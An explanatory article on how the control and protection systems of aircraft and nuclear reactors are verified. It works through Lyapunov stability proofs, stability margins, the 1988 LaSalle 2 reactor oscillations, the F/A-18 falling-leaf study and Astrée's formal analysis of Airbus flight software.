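# Verifying control systems in aircraft and nuclear reactors with formal methods, stability proofs and simulation

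## What does it mean to verify the control system of an aircraft or a reactor?

Verifying a control system means showing, before anyone relies on it, that it will do what its specification requires. In aircraft and nuclear plants, these systems act automatically, often faster than a crew or an operator could intervene, and some of their failures kill people. Manufacturers therefore have to show that a system is safe enough without waiting for accident data. They use mathematical proofs about the equations of motion, computer-checked reasoning about designs and code (formal methods), and simulation. A regulator then decides whether the evidence is good enough.

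This practice developed around controllers that engineers wrote rule by rule. Some newer controllers learn their behaviour from data instead, and it is unclear how much of the older evidence applies to them.

### Two feedback loops

An aircraft's pitch angle is the angle of its nose above or below the horizon. Suppose the autopilot's target is five degrees nose-up. Sensors measure the actual angle, and a computer subtracts it from the target and uses the difference to move the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail. This changes the force of the air on the tail, which rotates the aircraft, and the sensors measure the angle again. The cycle repeats many times a second. Engineers call the airframe the *plant*, the physical thing being controlled, and call the computer and the rule it follows the *controller*. The plant and controller form a *closed loop* because each acts on the other through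 sensors and actuators. The *tracking error* is the difference between the actual angle and the target.

A simple pitch controller needs only one line:

δ = K₁e − K₂q

Here δ is the nose-up elevator command, e is the tracking error, q is how fast the nose is already rising, and K₁ and K₂ are fixed numbers called gains. The first term pushes the nose towards the target. The second resists fast rotation so the nose does not swing past the target.

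A loop is *stable*, roughly, if the error dies away or stays small after a disturbance. A loop can be unstable even when every component works correctly. Suppose each correction removes a fraction k of the current error, so that the next error is (1 − k) times the last. With k = 0.5, an error of 4 degrees becomes 2, then 1, then 0.5. With k = 2.5, it becomes −6, then 9, then −13.5. Each correction in the second case is in the right direction but so strong that the error grows. Stability therefore depends on the whole closed loop, not just the controller. Gains that suit an airframe at low speed may be too strong at high speed, where the same elevator movement produces more force. A real airframe also has inertia and delays, which this example omits, so engineers use more advanced methods, including Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like quantities whose steady decrease proves stability.

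A reactor's control loop has the same parts. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into the core lowers the power and withdrawing them raises it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes one such loop, which tracks the average temperature of the coolant and so controls power indirectly. The pressure at the turbine, which indicates how much load the plant is carrying, sets a reference temperature, and the controller compares it with the highest average temperature measured in the coolant. The size of the difference, or error, determines how fast the rods move, and its sign determines the direction. When the turbine draws more steam, the coolant cools, the rods withdraw, and the core's power rises towards the new load.

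In another reactor's regulating system, described in NRC training slides, the reference temperature rises from 532 degrees Fahrenheit at zero power to 572.5 at full power. The rods stay still while the error is inside a narrow dead band, then move at 3 inches a minute for a modest error and 30 for a large one. The dead band shows that the designers wanted to keep the error small rather than drive it to zero, which would keep the rods moving constantly. Much of the mathematics of control is about working out how small the error will stay.

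### Control systems and protection systems

Other reactors regulate power more directly. One plant's design documentation describes an automatic power regulator that moves the control rods, under the heading *Control Systems Not Required for Safety*. The heading makes sense, even though the regulator changes the reactor's power, because a separate *protection system* backs up the control system.

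In the Westinghouse design, magnetic coils hold the rods up, and the current to the coils passes through two trip breakers in series. A trip signal opens the breakers, and opening either one cuts power to the coils, so every rod falls into the core by gravity. This mechanism doesn't track a target, but after months of doing nothing it has to act once, completely. The International Atomic Energy Agency's definition of a safety system, which the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) quotes in *Safety systems*, covers shutting the reactor down, removing the heat that the core still produces afterwards, and limiting the consequences of accidents. According to EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the UK EPR reactor, the protection system monitors thermal power, temperature and coolant pressure against limits, and starts cooling or safety injection when the plant needs it.

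Control loops and protection systems require different evidence. For a control loop, engineers must show that a continuous motion stays near its target. For a protection system, they must show that the system always takes the right action in time when a measurement passes its limit, which is largely a matter of logic.

A reactor can be shut down to a reasonably safe state, with the rods in and the cooling running, but an airliner's pitch loop has to keep working through failures because the aircraft cannot be shut down in flight. Designers therefore duplicate or triplicate the loop's sensors and computers.

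### Verification and validation

Suppose the specification of the pitch loop requires the angle to settle to within half a degree of the target in the four seconds after a five-degree command. Verification establishes whether the design does this at all the speeds, altitudes and loadings the specification covers. A design can meet its specification and still behave wrongly, so validation checks whether half a degree and four seconds are the right limits, and whether the specification omits something that matters, such as a sensor icing over.

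*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliner manufacturers, distinguishes validation from verification. Manufacturers should validate that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them.

Regulators define these terms differently. In ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), verification means checking that each phase of development meets the requirements set by the phase before. Validation means testing the finished hardware and software together against their functional, performance and interface requirements. A final acceptance test is therefore validation in ONR's terms but closer to verification in the FAA's. The FAA's usage has the advantage of giving a name to the question of whether the specification itself is correct, which checking against the specification cannot answer.

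### How reliable is reliable enough?

The FAA calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. No single failure may produce such a condition, and its average probability must be on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less. The limit is higher for less severe conditions, on the order of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, and 10⁻⁵ for a major one, which significantly reduces safety margins.

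The one-in-a-billion figure began as a rough estimate by the British regulator, working on Concorde in the 1960s. The regulator took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from aircraft systems. That set a limit of one per ten million flight hours for all systems together. The regulator then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred distinct catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each.

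The limit applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. A condition exactly at the limit has about a 9 percent chance of occurring in that time, and a hundred such conditions would give about nine occurrences. The FAA adds that the numbers are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

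Engineers calculate the 10⁻⁹ figure by combining the failure rates of parts and arguing that the parts fail independently. They can't establish it by testing, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The calculation works for components that wear out or break at random, but not for design mistakes, which are in every copy of the software from the first day. The FAA notes that manufacturers traditionally caught such mistakes in simple systems by exhaustive testing. For complex systems, either nobody can determine all the possible states or there are too many tests to run. The FAA instead accepts *development assurance*, a disciplined process for finding errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. Published software standards give the details of this process. The 10⁻⁹ figure therefore doesn't measure whether the software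 is correct, although people often speak as if it did.

Reactor protection systems act only when something goes wrong, so their reliability is measured in a different unit, the probability of failure *per demand*. This is the fraction of the times the plant needs the system that it does not respond. ONR considers 10⁻⁴, or one failure in ten thousand demands, the best figure that can justifiably be claimed for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques, though it does not require every plant to reach it. Without a robust justification, ONR expects a claim no better than about 3 × 10⁻¹, or roughly one failure in three. To claim a lower probability, the operator must show both that the system was produced to an excellent standard and that people independent of its suppliers have examined it thoroughly.

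If a plant needs its protection system once a year, a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand means one failure every ten thousand years on average. If that is too often, the plant needs a second system. A backup that fails once in a thousand demands would reduce the probability of both failing to 10⁻⁷, but only if the two never fail for a common reason, and two computers built from the same specification might well do so. ONR therefore wants one system to use no computer when the most important safety functions require diverse systems and another of those systems is computer-based.

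### Three kinds of evidence

*Formal verification of Cyber Physical Systems for everyone* (Garoche, 2014) describes the development of an aircraft controller as a chain of steps. Control engineers start from differential equations that describe the plant, usually simplify them around particular flight conditions, and design a continuous control law. They convert this law into a version that a computer can run in discrete steps, then add a safety architecture around it, for example three copies of each sensor feeding a voter. The last steps are producing the code and the binary that runs on the aircraft.

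Different things can go wrong at each link. The control law may be unstable, or stable only for the simplified model of the plant. The architecture may pass on a bad value when two sensors fail together. The code replaces the control law's real numbers with floating-point numbers of limited precision, and it can overflow or read the wrong memory location.

The three kinds of evidence apply to different parts of this chain. In a *theoretical demonstration*, engineers use equations that model the plant and the controller to prove that the closed loop has a property such as stability. *Formal methods* apply to designs and code, using software tools to check every behaviour of a program, or of a model of it, against a precisely written property. In *simulation*, engineers run a computer model of the closed loop, sometimes connected to real hardware, through chosen or random cases and inspect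 the results. The first two methods can cover infinitely many cases, provided their models are right. Simulation covers only the cases that engineers run, but it can include turbulence, worn actuators and other details that would make a proof unmanageable.

The division into formal methods, stability proofs and simulation is a working one, and the categories overlap. A proof assistant can check a stability argument, and an analysis of code can use a Lyapunov function supplied by control engineers. Philippe (2011), in *Verification, Validation, and Certification of Aerospace Control Systems*, a contribution to a report from the IEEE Control Systems Society, instead divides the work into analytical, simulation-based and experimental methods. This scheme includes physical tests but has no separate category for formal methods. Analysis first finds the worst cases, which then guide randomised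 simulation, and both methods help to choose the scenarios for hardware and flight tests. Flight tests also support the proofs and simulations, all of which rely on a model of the plant, by providing measurements to compare the model with the aircraft.

Verification is expensive. Philippe gives a Lockheed Martin breakdown of development costs for safety-critical flight controls, in which testing accounts for 34 percent, software for 20 percent and the control law itself for only 9 percent.

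### Learned controllers

A *learned controller* is a controller, or part of one, that engineers have trained on data or by trial and error instead of writing it from requirements. It is usually a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure changes until the outputs score well. Such a controller lacks three things that the one-line pitch law has.

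A neural network controller lacks requirements traceable to each part. Under DO-178, the main standard for airborne software, every item must link back to the requirement that called for it, as Garoche explains, and code that serves no requirement should not be there. An engineer can explain why K₂ is in the pitch law, but nobody can explain what an individual weight is for in even a small network with two inputs, two layers of 50 units and one output, which has 2,751 weights.

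The network as a whole can still have a specification. *No Trust without regulation!* (2023) separates learned systems that have a formal specification from those that have none. Control applications usually fall in the first group. The paper's example is ACAS-Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, where the required behaviour is defined mathematically and the open question is whether the learned version satisfies it. For systems in the second group, formal analysis can still check robustness, meaning whether the output stays stable when the input changes slightly. A network that identifies a runway in a camera image would belong in this group, since nobody has defined mathematically what a runway looks like. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report from a series of research workshops, similarly distinguishes control modules, which engineers may be able to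 verify formally, from neural networks that handle perception, which they would have to verify statistically.

Second, the network lacks simple equations. Classical proofs work because the controller has a few terms that an engineer can combine with the plant's equations and rearrange by hand. Anyone with the network's weights can write it out as an exact formula, but that formula has thousands of terms, far too many to rearrange by hand.

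A neural network's behaviour between tested points is also unknown. If a linear pitch law commands 2 and 4 degrees at two test points, it commands exactly 3 degrees halfway between them. A network that passes both tests could command 3 degrees there, or 9, and the two results alone cannot rule out 9. Conventional software can have sudden jumps too, but they come from branches that a reviewer can find in the code. A jump in a network's output can't be traced to a line of code in this way.

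The three gaps are the main problem for learned controllers that stop changing before they enter service. Other learned controllers keep adapting while they operate. Verification at design time assumes certain facts about the system and its surroundings, but Topcu and colleagues point out that these facts change at run time in controllers that adapt. They argue that engineers would then have to verify provisionally and keep re-checking their assumptions for as long as the system is in use.

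## How does the tracking error show that a control loop is stable?

The simplest stability proof starts from an equation for how fast the tracking error changes. If engineers can show that the error must shrink whenever it is large, they know that the loop is stable and how far from its target it can stay. They don't have to solve the equation for every possible gust, because the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov proved in 1892 that finding one energy-like quantity that keeps falling is enough to show stability. The proof is simplest when the controller follows fixed rules, because a controller that adapts in flight keeps changing the equation.

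### A worked proof

Suppose that the controlled quantity x obeys

x' = x + u + d

The prime means the rate of change per second, u is the controller's command, and d is a disturbance, such as a gust, that stays between -0.5 and 0.5. With no command and no disturbance, x doubles about every 0.7 seconds, so the plant is unstable on its own. The controller has to make x follow a target r, which may change over time.

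The tracking error is e = x − r. (The sign is the reverse of the one in the pitch law, which makes no difference to the error's size.) The controller is

u = −x + r' − 4e

The first term cancels the plant's own tendency to grow, the second moves x along with the target, and the third pushes the error towards zero. Putting this command into the plant's equation gives x' = r' − 4e + d. Since e' = x' − r', the error obeys

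e' = −4e + d

Now take V = e²/2 as the Lyapunov function. It is zero when x is on target and positive everywhere else. Its rate of change is e times e', and the disturbance does most harm when it pushes the error outwards at its full strength of 0.5:

V' = −4e² + ed ≤ −4e² + 0.5|e| = −4|e|(|e| − 0.125)

The right-hand side is negative whenever |e| is greater than 0.125, so V falls whenever the error is outside the band |e| ≤ 0.125. An error inside the band stays there, because V would have to rise at the edge for it to leave. The *ultimate bound* is therefore 0.125. This controller has no smaller bound, since a constant disturbance of 0.5 holds the error at exactly 0.125.

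The same equation also shows how fast the error shrinks. An error that starts at 1 falls below 0.15 within 0.9 seconds, whatever the disturbance does within its limit. Raising the gain from 4 to 40 would shrink the bound to 0.0125, but it would also make the loop much less tolerant of delay.

This error equation can be solved by hand, so the Lyapunov function was not necessary here. A Lyapunov function is useful when the equation has several variables multiplied together and no formula for the solution exists, because engineers can still calculate V' at any state without knowing the system's earlier or later states.

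### Stability, asymptotic stability and bounds

A pendulum without friction keeps swinging to the same height after a nudge. It is *stable*, because a small enough nudge keeps the swing within any chosen limit. Friction makes the pendulum *asymptotically stable*, which means that the swing also dies away. In a light, gusty wind the pendulum never comes to rest, but friction eventually keeps the swing below a certain size, called an ultimate bound. The pendulum's energy stays constant without friction and drains away when there is friction but no wind. In the wind, the energy is certain to fall only when the swing is large.

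The worked loop is asymptotically stable without the disturbance, because V' = −4e² is negative everywhere except at the target. Once the disturbance is included, engineers can prove only the bound on the error. That is usually the most they can prove for real aircraft and reactors, which are always subject to disturbances. They still have to compare the bound with the specification, since a bound of 0.125 would not meet a requirement of 0.1.

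### What happens when the model is wrong

The controller cancels the plant's growth by subtracting x, which works only if the coefficient of x in the plant's equation really is 1. Suppose that it is 1.5. The controller then leaves 0.5x uncancelled, and because x = e + r, the error obeys

e' = −3.5e + 0.5r + d

If the target stays between −1 and 1, the last two terms add up to at most 1, and the bound grows to 1/3.5, or 0.286. A 50 percent error in the coefficient has more than doubled the bound. If the true coefficient is 3, the bound is 1.25, which is larger than the target ever gets, and at 5 the feedback can no longer stabilize the plant.

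Engineers can allow for this kind of mistake if they know roughly how large it is. If the coefficient lies between 0.5 and 1.5, they can do the proof for the worst value in that range and claim 0.286 for every value in it. The result is weaker but applies to more aircraft.

A delay is harder to allow for because it changes the form of the equation. Suppose that measurements reach the controller τ seconds late. With the target fixed at zero and no disturbance, the controller's −x and −4e together feed back −5 times the old value of x:

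x'(t) = x(t) − 5x(t − τ)

At the edge of instability, x oscillates with constant amplitude. Substituting an oscillation of frequency ω into this equation gives two conditions, 5 cos(ωτ) = 1 and 5 sin(ωτ) = ω. Both hold when ω is about 4.9 radians per second and τ is about 0.28 seconds. With any longer delay, the corrections arrive so late that they amplify the oscillation, which repeats about once every 1.3 seconds. For the controller with a gain of 40, the limit on the delay is only 0.04 seconds.

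The Lyapunov proof contains no mistake in either case. It is a correct proof about an equation that no longer describes the plant.

### Gain and phase margins

Flight control engineers usually express a loop's tolerance for such errors as two *stability margins*. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the feedback can change before the loop becomes unstable. Engineers state it in decibels, where 6 dB is a factor of two. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can take, expressed as an angle, where 360 degrees is a full cycle of oscillation. Engineers measure it at the frequency where a signal comes back the same size after going once round the loop. *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Controllers to the Falling-Leaf Mode* (Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas, 2011) gives a typical requirement for certifying a flight control law as at least 6 dB of gain margin and 45 degrees of phase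 margin.

In the worked loop, a signal at 4.9 radians per second comes back the same size, and the phase margin at that frequency is 78 degrees, or 1.37 radians. Dividing 1.37 by 4.9 gives a delay limit of 0.28 seconds, the same as before. The feedback can weaken to a fifth of its strength before it fails to stabilize the plant. The model has no upper limit on the gain, which is a sign that it is too simple, since every real loop has some delay.

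Adding a delay of 0.1 seconds makes the example more realistic. The gain can then roughly triple before the loop becomes unstable, which is a margin of 9.6 dB, and the phase margin falls to 50 degrees, so the loop passes the usual requirement. With a delay of 0.15 seconds, the margins are 5.9 dB and 36 degrees, so the loop fails the requirement, although it is still stable. The requirement allows for effects that the engineers left out of the model.

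Stability margins have two weaknesses. Engineers calculate them from linear equations, which describe the aircraft well only near one flight condition, so they repeat the calculation at many speeds, altitudes and bank angles. For the classical margins, they also vary only one feedback channel at a time, although errors in the model may affect several at once.

### Decay ratio and the LaSalle oscillations

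A boiling-water reactor has a delayed feedback loop even without a controller. Water boils as it flows up past the fuel. If the flow drops briefly, more steam forms, and the extra steam takes time to rise. It resists the flow most near the top, where there is most steam, so the resistance responds late to the change in flow. If the delay is long enough, extra flow at the bottom meets less total resistance instead of more, and the disturbance reinforces itself.

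More steam also lowers the core's power, because steam slows neutrons less than liquid water does, and slower neutrons split more uranium. As the power falls, less steam forms, denser water moves in and the power rises again. According to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, oscillations are most likely when power is high and flow is low.

Reactor engineers measure this kind of stability with the *decay ratio*, the height of one peak of an oscillation divided by the height of the previous peak, both taken from the average level. With a decay ratio of 0.6, a 10 percent swing in power is followed by swings of 6, 3.6 and 2.2 percent. At a ratio of 1, the oscillation never dies away. Above 1, it grows until nonlinear effects hold it to a steady oscillation called a limit cycle. According to the manual, the peaks of a limit cycle can be many times the reactor's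 full rated power.

The designers of early boiling-water reactors kept the ratio below 0.5, but later cores had higher power densities and ratios closer to 1. According to its *Information Notice No. 88-39* (1988), the NRC accepted a ratio below 0.8, calculated with the methods of the manufacturer General Electric, as evidence that a core was stable. For LaSalle 2, a reactor in Illinois, the calculated ratio was 0.60.

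On 9 March 1988 the LaSalle 2 reactor was running steadily at 84 percent power when a technician testing a water-level instrument opened the wrong valve. This caused false readings, which tripped both pumps that drive water through the core. The flow fell to what natural circulation could sustain, and power dropped to about 40 percent. The heaters that warm the incoming water then began to shut off. Within four minutes the water was 45 degrees Fahrenheit colder, which raised the power again while the flow stayed low.

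About five minutes after the pumps stopped, the operators saw average power swinging between 25 and 50 percent every two or three seconds. They tried to restart a pump and failed, which may have been lucky, because a restart would have driven cold water into an unstable core and raised its power further. At about seven minutes, as they prepared to shut the reactor down by hand, power passed 118 percent and triggered an automatic shutdown. A high-speed recorder showed much larger swings than the operators' displays had, reaching about 75 percent of full power from trough to peak. Extrapolating the trace to the moment of shutdown gave a swing of at least 100 percent. The fuel stayed within its limits.

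The core should have been stable by a wide margin. General Electric's method had a stated uncertainty of 20 percent, and adding that to 0.60 still gives a ratio well below 1. The NRC's *AEOD Concerns Regarding the Power Oscillation Event at LaSalle 2 (BWR-5)* (1988) cites a review in which the plant's owner found that conditions during the event were only slightly more severe than the calculation had assumed. When General Electric repeated the analysis with data from the event, the result depended strongly on how power was distributed in the core, and on how power, flow and water temperature changed during the transient. The NRC concluded that the licensing calculation did not reliably predict whether a core would be stable in all operating conditions.

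General Electric had advised operators in 1984 to insert control rods immediately after losing the pumps. LaSalle's owner left this advice out of its procedures and did not train its operators on it because the calculated decay ratio was so low. An NRC memo described "serious deficiencies in the core stability analysis" for LaSalle and perhaps for other reactors, and the NRC asked the operators of all boiling-water reactors to ensure their procedures, instruments and training were adequate.

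Later events showed that a safe boundary is hard to calculate. In 1992 a reactor in Washington State oscillated during startup with a mixture of two fuel designs in its core. Later analysis indicated that the mixture was less stable than a full core of either design. Most US boiling-water reactors have since been fitted with instruments that detect oscillations directly and shut the reactor down. According to the NRC manual, these instruments shut down the reactor at the Perry plant in Ohio in December 2004, nine minutes after its pumps dropped to low speed. The operators had been unable to see any oscillation on their own displays.

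### Regions of attraction

Decay ratios and stability margins both describe small disturbances. A linear loop that recovers from a small disturbance recovers from a large one too, but this is not true of real aircraft. Consider an error that obeys

e' = −e + e³

If the tracking error e follows e' = −e + e³, the cubed term is negligible for small errors and the loop looks stable. But with V = e²/2, V' = −e²(1 − e²), which is negative only while |e| is less than 1. An error that starts at 0.99 therefore shrinks to zero, while one that starts at 1.01 keeps growing. The set of starting states from which a loop returns to its target is its *region of attraction*, which here is the interval between −1 and 1. A linear analysis at the target can't find the ends of this interval because it leaves out the cubed term.

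The F/A-18 Hornet, a US Navy fighter, had an edge of this kind. In a motion called the falling leaf, the aircraft goes out of control, rolling back and forth at up to 120 degrees a second and yawing at up to 50. Its sideslip, the angle at which the air meets it from the side, swings by 40 degrees each way. Its angle of attack, at which the air meets the wing from below, reaches 70 degrees, and the aircraft loses lift. Chakraborty and colleagues note that verification and validation did not detect the problem, and that the Navy lost several aircraft to it. In 2001 the Navy and Boeing revised the control law, mainly by feeding estimates of the sideslip angle and its rate of change to the ailerons, the surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft. Flight tests with aggressive manoeuvres showed that the new law suppressed the motion.

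Chakraborty and colleagues used this history to check whether standard methods could distinguish the bad control law from the good one. They built a model of the aircraft from published flight data and calculated the classical margins at eight flight conditions. In the worst condition, a turn at 35 degrees of bank with 10 degrees of sideslip, both laws still easily met the usual requirement in every channel. Their margins were almost the same, and the original law's were larger in the aileron channel.

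More advanced linear methods did find a difference between the two control laws. One of them, μ analysis, finds the smallest modelling error of a given kind that would make the loop unstable. The two laws were again about equal when errors stayed within separate channels, but the revised law tolerated errors about 50 percent larger when an error in one channel could affect another. This is evidence in favour of the method, but the researchers already knew that the falling leaf couples roll and yaw. An engineer in the 1980s would have had to suspect that coupling before choosing to test for errors that cross channels.

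| Measure | Original law | Revised law |
|---|---|---|
| Gain margin, aileron | 43.4 dB | 38.3 dB |
| Gain margin, rudder | 20.8 dB | 20.5 dB |
| Phase margin, rudder | 68.7° | 69.5° |
| Phase margin, horizontal tail | 66.8° | 66.8° |
| Largest tolerated error across channels (μ analysis) | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Region of attraction, size proved | 2.006 | 4.299 |
| Region of attraction, size at which a simulation diverged | 2.298 | 5.895 |

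The last two rows come from a companion paper with the same main title, in which Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas (2011) estimated the region of attraction in a steady turn at 35 degrees of bank. Their model has seven variables, so the region is seven-dimensional, and they looked for the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it. An ellipsoid of size 1 reaches 10 degrees of sideslip and 25 degrees of angle of attack either side of their values in the steady turn, with similar allowances for the other variables. The ellipsoid's width grows with the square root of its size.

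To prove that an ellipsoid lies inside the region, they needed a Lyapunov function that decreases throughout the ellipsoid. Such a function is too hard to guess for seven variables, so they had a computer search for one among polynomials. The search uses the fact that a sum of squares is never negative. For example, 2x² − 2xy + y² is never negative because it equals x² + (x − y)². Testing directly whether a large polynomial ever goes negative is extremely hard, but Seiler, Balas and Packard describe how to turn the search for a sum of squares into a matrix problem that available software can solve.

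The size of the proved region depends heavily on the Lyapunov function that the search finds. With the standard function from the linearised equations, the size was only 0.005 for the original control law and 0.008 for the revised one. A better quadratic function raised these to 0.89 and 3.7, and polynomials of degree four raised them to 2.006 and 4.299 after nearly eight hours of computing for each law. The aircraft model was the same throughout, so a small proved region may only mean that the Lyapunov function was poor.

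Chakraborty and colleagues therefore also looked for an upper bound. They ran two million random simulations for each law (a Monte Carlo search) to find the smallest ellipsoid with a starting state on its surface from which the model never recovered. For the original law, the size of the largest ellipsoid from which the model always recovers lies between 2.006 and 2.298, a range narrow enough for engineering purposes. The revised law's range is wider, but its lower end is well above the original's upper end, so in this model the revised law recovers from a larger ellipsoid of starting states.

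If everything else is at its steady value, the original law provably recovers from up to 14 degrees of sideslip, or from angles of attack between −15 and 55 degrees. The revised law provably recovers from up to 21 degrees of sideslip, or from angles of attack between −32 and 72 degrees. Its proved region in all seven dimensions has about 14 times the volume, which is less impressive than it sounds because modest gains in each dimension multiply. A fully developed falling leaf reaches 40 degrees of sideslip, which is outside the proved range of both laws. The revised law makes it harder to knock the aircraft out of control, but the proof does not show that a pilot already in the falling leaf would recover.

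A region of attraction also does not show how far the aircraft swings before it settles. *Reachability Analysis Using Dissipation Inequalities For Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2018) calculates outer limits on the states that an F/A-18 model with the same seven variables can pass through, starting from an ellipsoid of size 1.

### What the equations leave out

A Lyapunov proof covers every starting state in its region, every disturbance within the stated limit and all future time. But it applies to equations, and those in the F/A-18 study did not closely match the aircraft. The researchers considered their aerodynamic model reasonably accurate for angles of attack from 0 to 60 degrees, but the proof for the revised control law covers a wider range. They then replaced that model with cubic polynomials, because the search works only on polynomials. At about a tenth of the points they sampled,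 the polynomials differed from the fuller equations by more than 10 percent.

Chakraborty and colleagues also left out the limits on how far and how fast the control surfaces can move, which their method could not handle. Such limits can change the result. Suppose the command u in the worked loop cannot exceed 2 in either direction. If the disturbance pushes upwards at 0.5, x keeps growing from any starting point above 1.5, because even a full command of −2 is too weak to bring it back. The loop therefore no longer recovers from every starting state. They checked for this effect by simulating the full aircraft model, with its actuator limits, from many starting states inside the proved regions. The model recovered every time, which is good evidence but not part of the proof.

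A faulty sensor can make the measured error look small while the true error is large. If the sensor in the worked loop reads 0.1 too high, the controller drives x to the wrong value and the bound on the true error doubles to 0.25, but nothing in the loop reveals this. A reactor's sensors can also hide an oscillation. In tests at the Caorso plant in Italy in the 1980s, power rose in one half of the core while it fell in the other. Local detectors registered swings of 60 percent, but the instruments that average over the core showed only 12 percent.

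Finally, the proof assumes that the controller acts continuously and calculates perfectly, but the real controller is a program. If the program reads x at intervals and holds its command between readings, the example loop becomes unstable once the interval exceeds about 0.41 seconds. Engineers can include the interval in the equations and prove stability again. That proof would still assume that the program evaluates −x + r' − 4e correctly, so they also have to examine the code for errors such as a reversed sign or a branch that skips the update.

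## What can formal methods prove about flight control software?

Formal methods can prove that a flight control program never divides by zero or overflows, and that each of its functions returns what its specification requires. Such a proof covers every input that the specification allows, which no set of tests can do. It does not show that the specification is right, or that the aircraft behaves as the designers assumed. Airbus has used two techniques on its code, abstract interpretation and deductive proof. Both can be followed on three lines that choose a gain for a pitch controller:

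```
j = i + 1;
w = (s - v[i]) / (v[j] - v[i]);
K = (1 - w) * g[i] + w * g[j];
```

Here s is the airspeed, v is a table of four speeds (100, 150, 200 and 250 knots) and g is a table of the gain for each speed (4, 3, 2.4 and 2). The index i is the position in v of the nearest speed below s, counting from 0. At 170 knots, i is 1 and w is 0.4, so the code adds 60 percent of 3 to 40 percent of 2.4 and sets K to 2.76.

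### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation runs a program on whole ranges of values at once. If i can be anything from 0 to 2, then j lies between 1 and 3, so the program never reads past the end of the table. The value v[i] lies between 100 and 200, and v[j] between 150 and 250, so v[j] − v[i] lies between −50 and 150. That range contains zero, so the tool warns of a possible division by zero.

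This is a false alarm. The difference is always 50 because j is always one more than i, but the analysis missed this because it kept a separate range for each variable. The ranges contain every value that can occur and some that can't, so the absence of an alarm proves that no such error can occur, but an engineer has to check whether an alarm is real. Analysing the cases i = 0, 1 and 2 separately removes this alarm, because the analysis then computes a difference of exactly 50 in each case.

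Loops need an extra step, because a controller's main loop runs for hours and the tool can't analyze every pass. It looks for an *invariant*, here a range that the variable never leaves once inside it. Suppose a loop repeats e = 0.6e + 0.1d, with e starting at 0 and d anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. After one pass e lies within ±0.05, then ±0.08, then ±0.098, and the range keeps growing by smaller amounts. The tool therefore tries a wider range, say ±0.2, and computes one more pass from there. The result, ±0.17, fits inside ±0.2, so e never leaves ±0.2.

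Monniaux and Miné explain in *Verification of Control System Software* that no tool can catch every bug in every program and also never raise a false alarm. This is a theorem about computation, so better engineering won't remove the limit. A tool is called *sound* if it never misses an error of the kind it looks for, and its designers have to work to keep false alarms few.

### Astrée at Airbus

In 1996 an arithmetic overflow in software caused the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which renewed the aerospace industry's interest in such tools. Researchers in Paris later built Astrée, a sound analyser for control programs written in C. It looks for *run-time errors*, such as overflows, divisions by zero and reads outside an array. After many of these errors, the rules of C no longer define what the program does, so a proof about any later line can't be relied on.

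AbsInt, which sells Astrée, says the tool proved in 2003 that the primary flight control software of one Airbus model contained no run-time errors, analysing 132,000 lines in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. Monniaux and Miné, one of whom helped develop Astrée, report in a summary that it later analysed the A380's fly-by-wire code in 14 hours with no false alarms. Both times exclude the work people did before the final run.

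*Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, by the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas, describes that work. They analysed a control program of about 200,000 lines with over 10,000 global variables. Each run took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms. Adjusting the settings for loops reduced this to 327. Many of the remaining alarms came from one interpolation function with the same weakness as the gain table above, and the engineers removed them, again by telling Astrée to treat each table position separately. This also removed other alarms that had followed from them, leaving only 11. The engineers eventually eliminated every false alarm.

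At least one of the 11 was genuine. The program added two constants whose sum was too large for its integer type, and the C standard leaves the result to the compiler. Most compilers handle this as the programmer intended, so the fault was minor.

Engineers have to investigate every alarm, because one can hide another. If a program computes 1/X on two successive lines and X might be zero, Astrée warns only about the first line. It assumes that the program stops there if X is zero, so it treats X as non-zero from then on.

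Astrée achieves this precision on a narrow class of programs, which run on a fixed schedule and use no recursion, concurrency or dynamic memory allocation. Its developers also added special methods for common operations in control programs, such as filtering sensor signals, where simple ranges of values had produced many false overflow warnings. Astrée would do less well on other kinds of programs.

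Souyris and Delmas caution that a program free of run-time errors is not necessarily safe. A pitch law with a reversed sign would pass the analysis because the mistake does not cause a run-time error such as division by zero.

### Deductive proof

To catch a reversed sign, engineers have to state what the code should compute. In deductive proof, they do this by attaching a *contract* to each function. The contract has a precondition, which must be true when the function starts, and a postcondition, which is then guaranteed to be true when it ends. The computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced the idea in 1969.

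A sensible postcondition for the gain code is that K lies between g[i] and g[j]. The tool starts from this statement and works backwards. The third line makes K a mixture of two different gains, so K lies between them only if w is between 0 and 1. The second line gives a w in that range only if s lies between v[i] and v[j], given that the speeds in the table increase. The first line sets j to i + 1. The code therefore meets its postcondition if v[i] ≤ s ≤ v[i+1] at the start. A theorem prover then checks that the precondition the engineer wrote implies this condition.

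At 260 knots, which is beyond the end of the table, the precondition is false. With i = 2, the code sets K to 1.92, which is outside its intended range. The proof is still correct because it does not cover that speed. Someone has to show that the aircraft or the rest of the program keeps s within the table.

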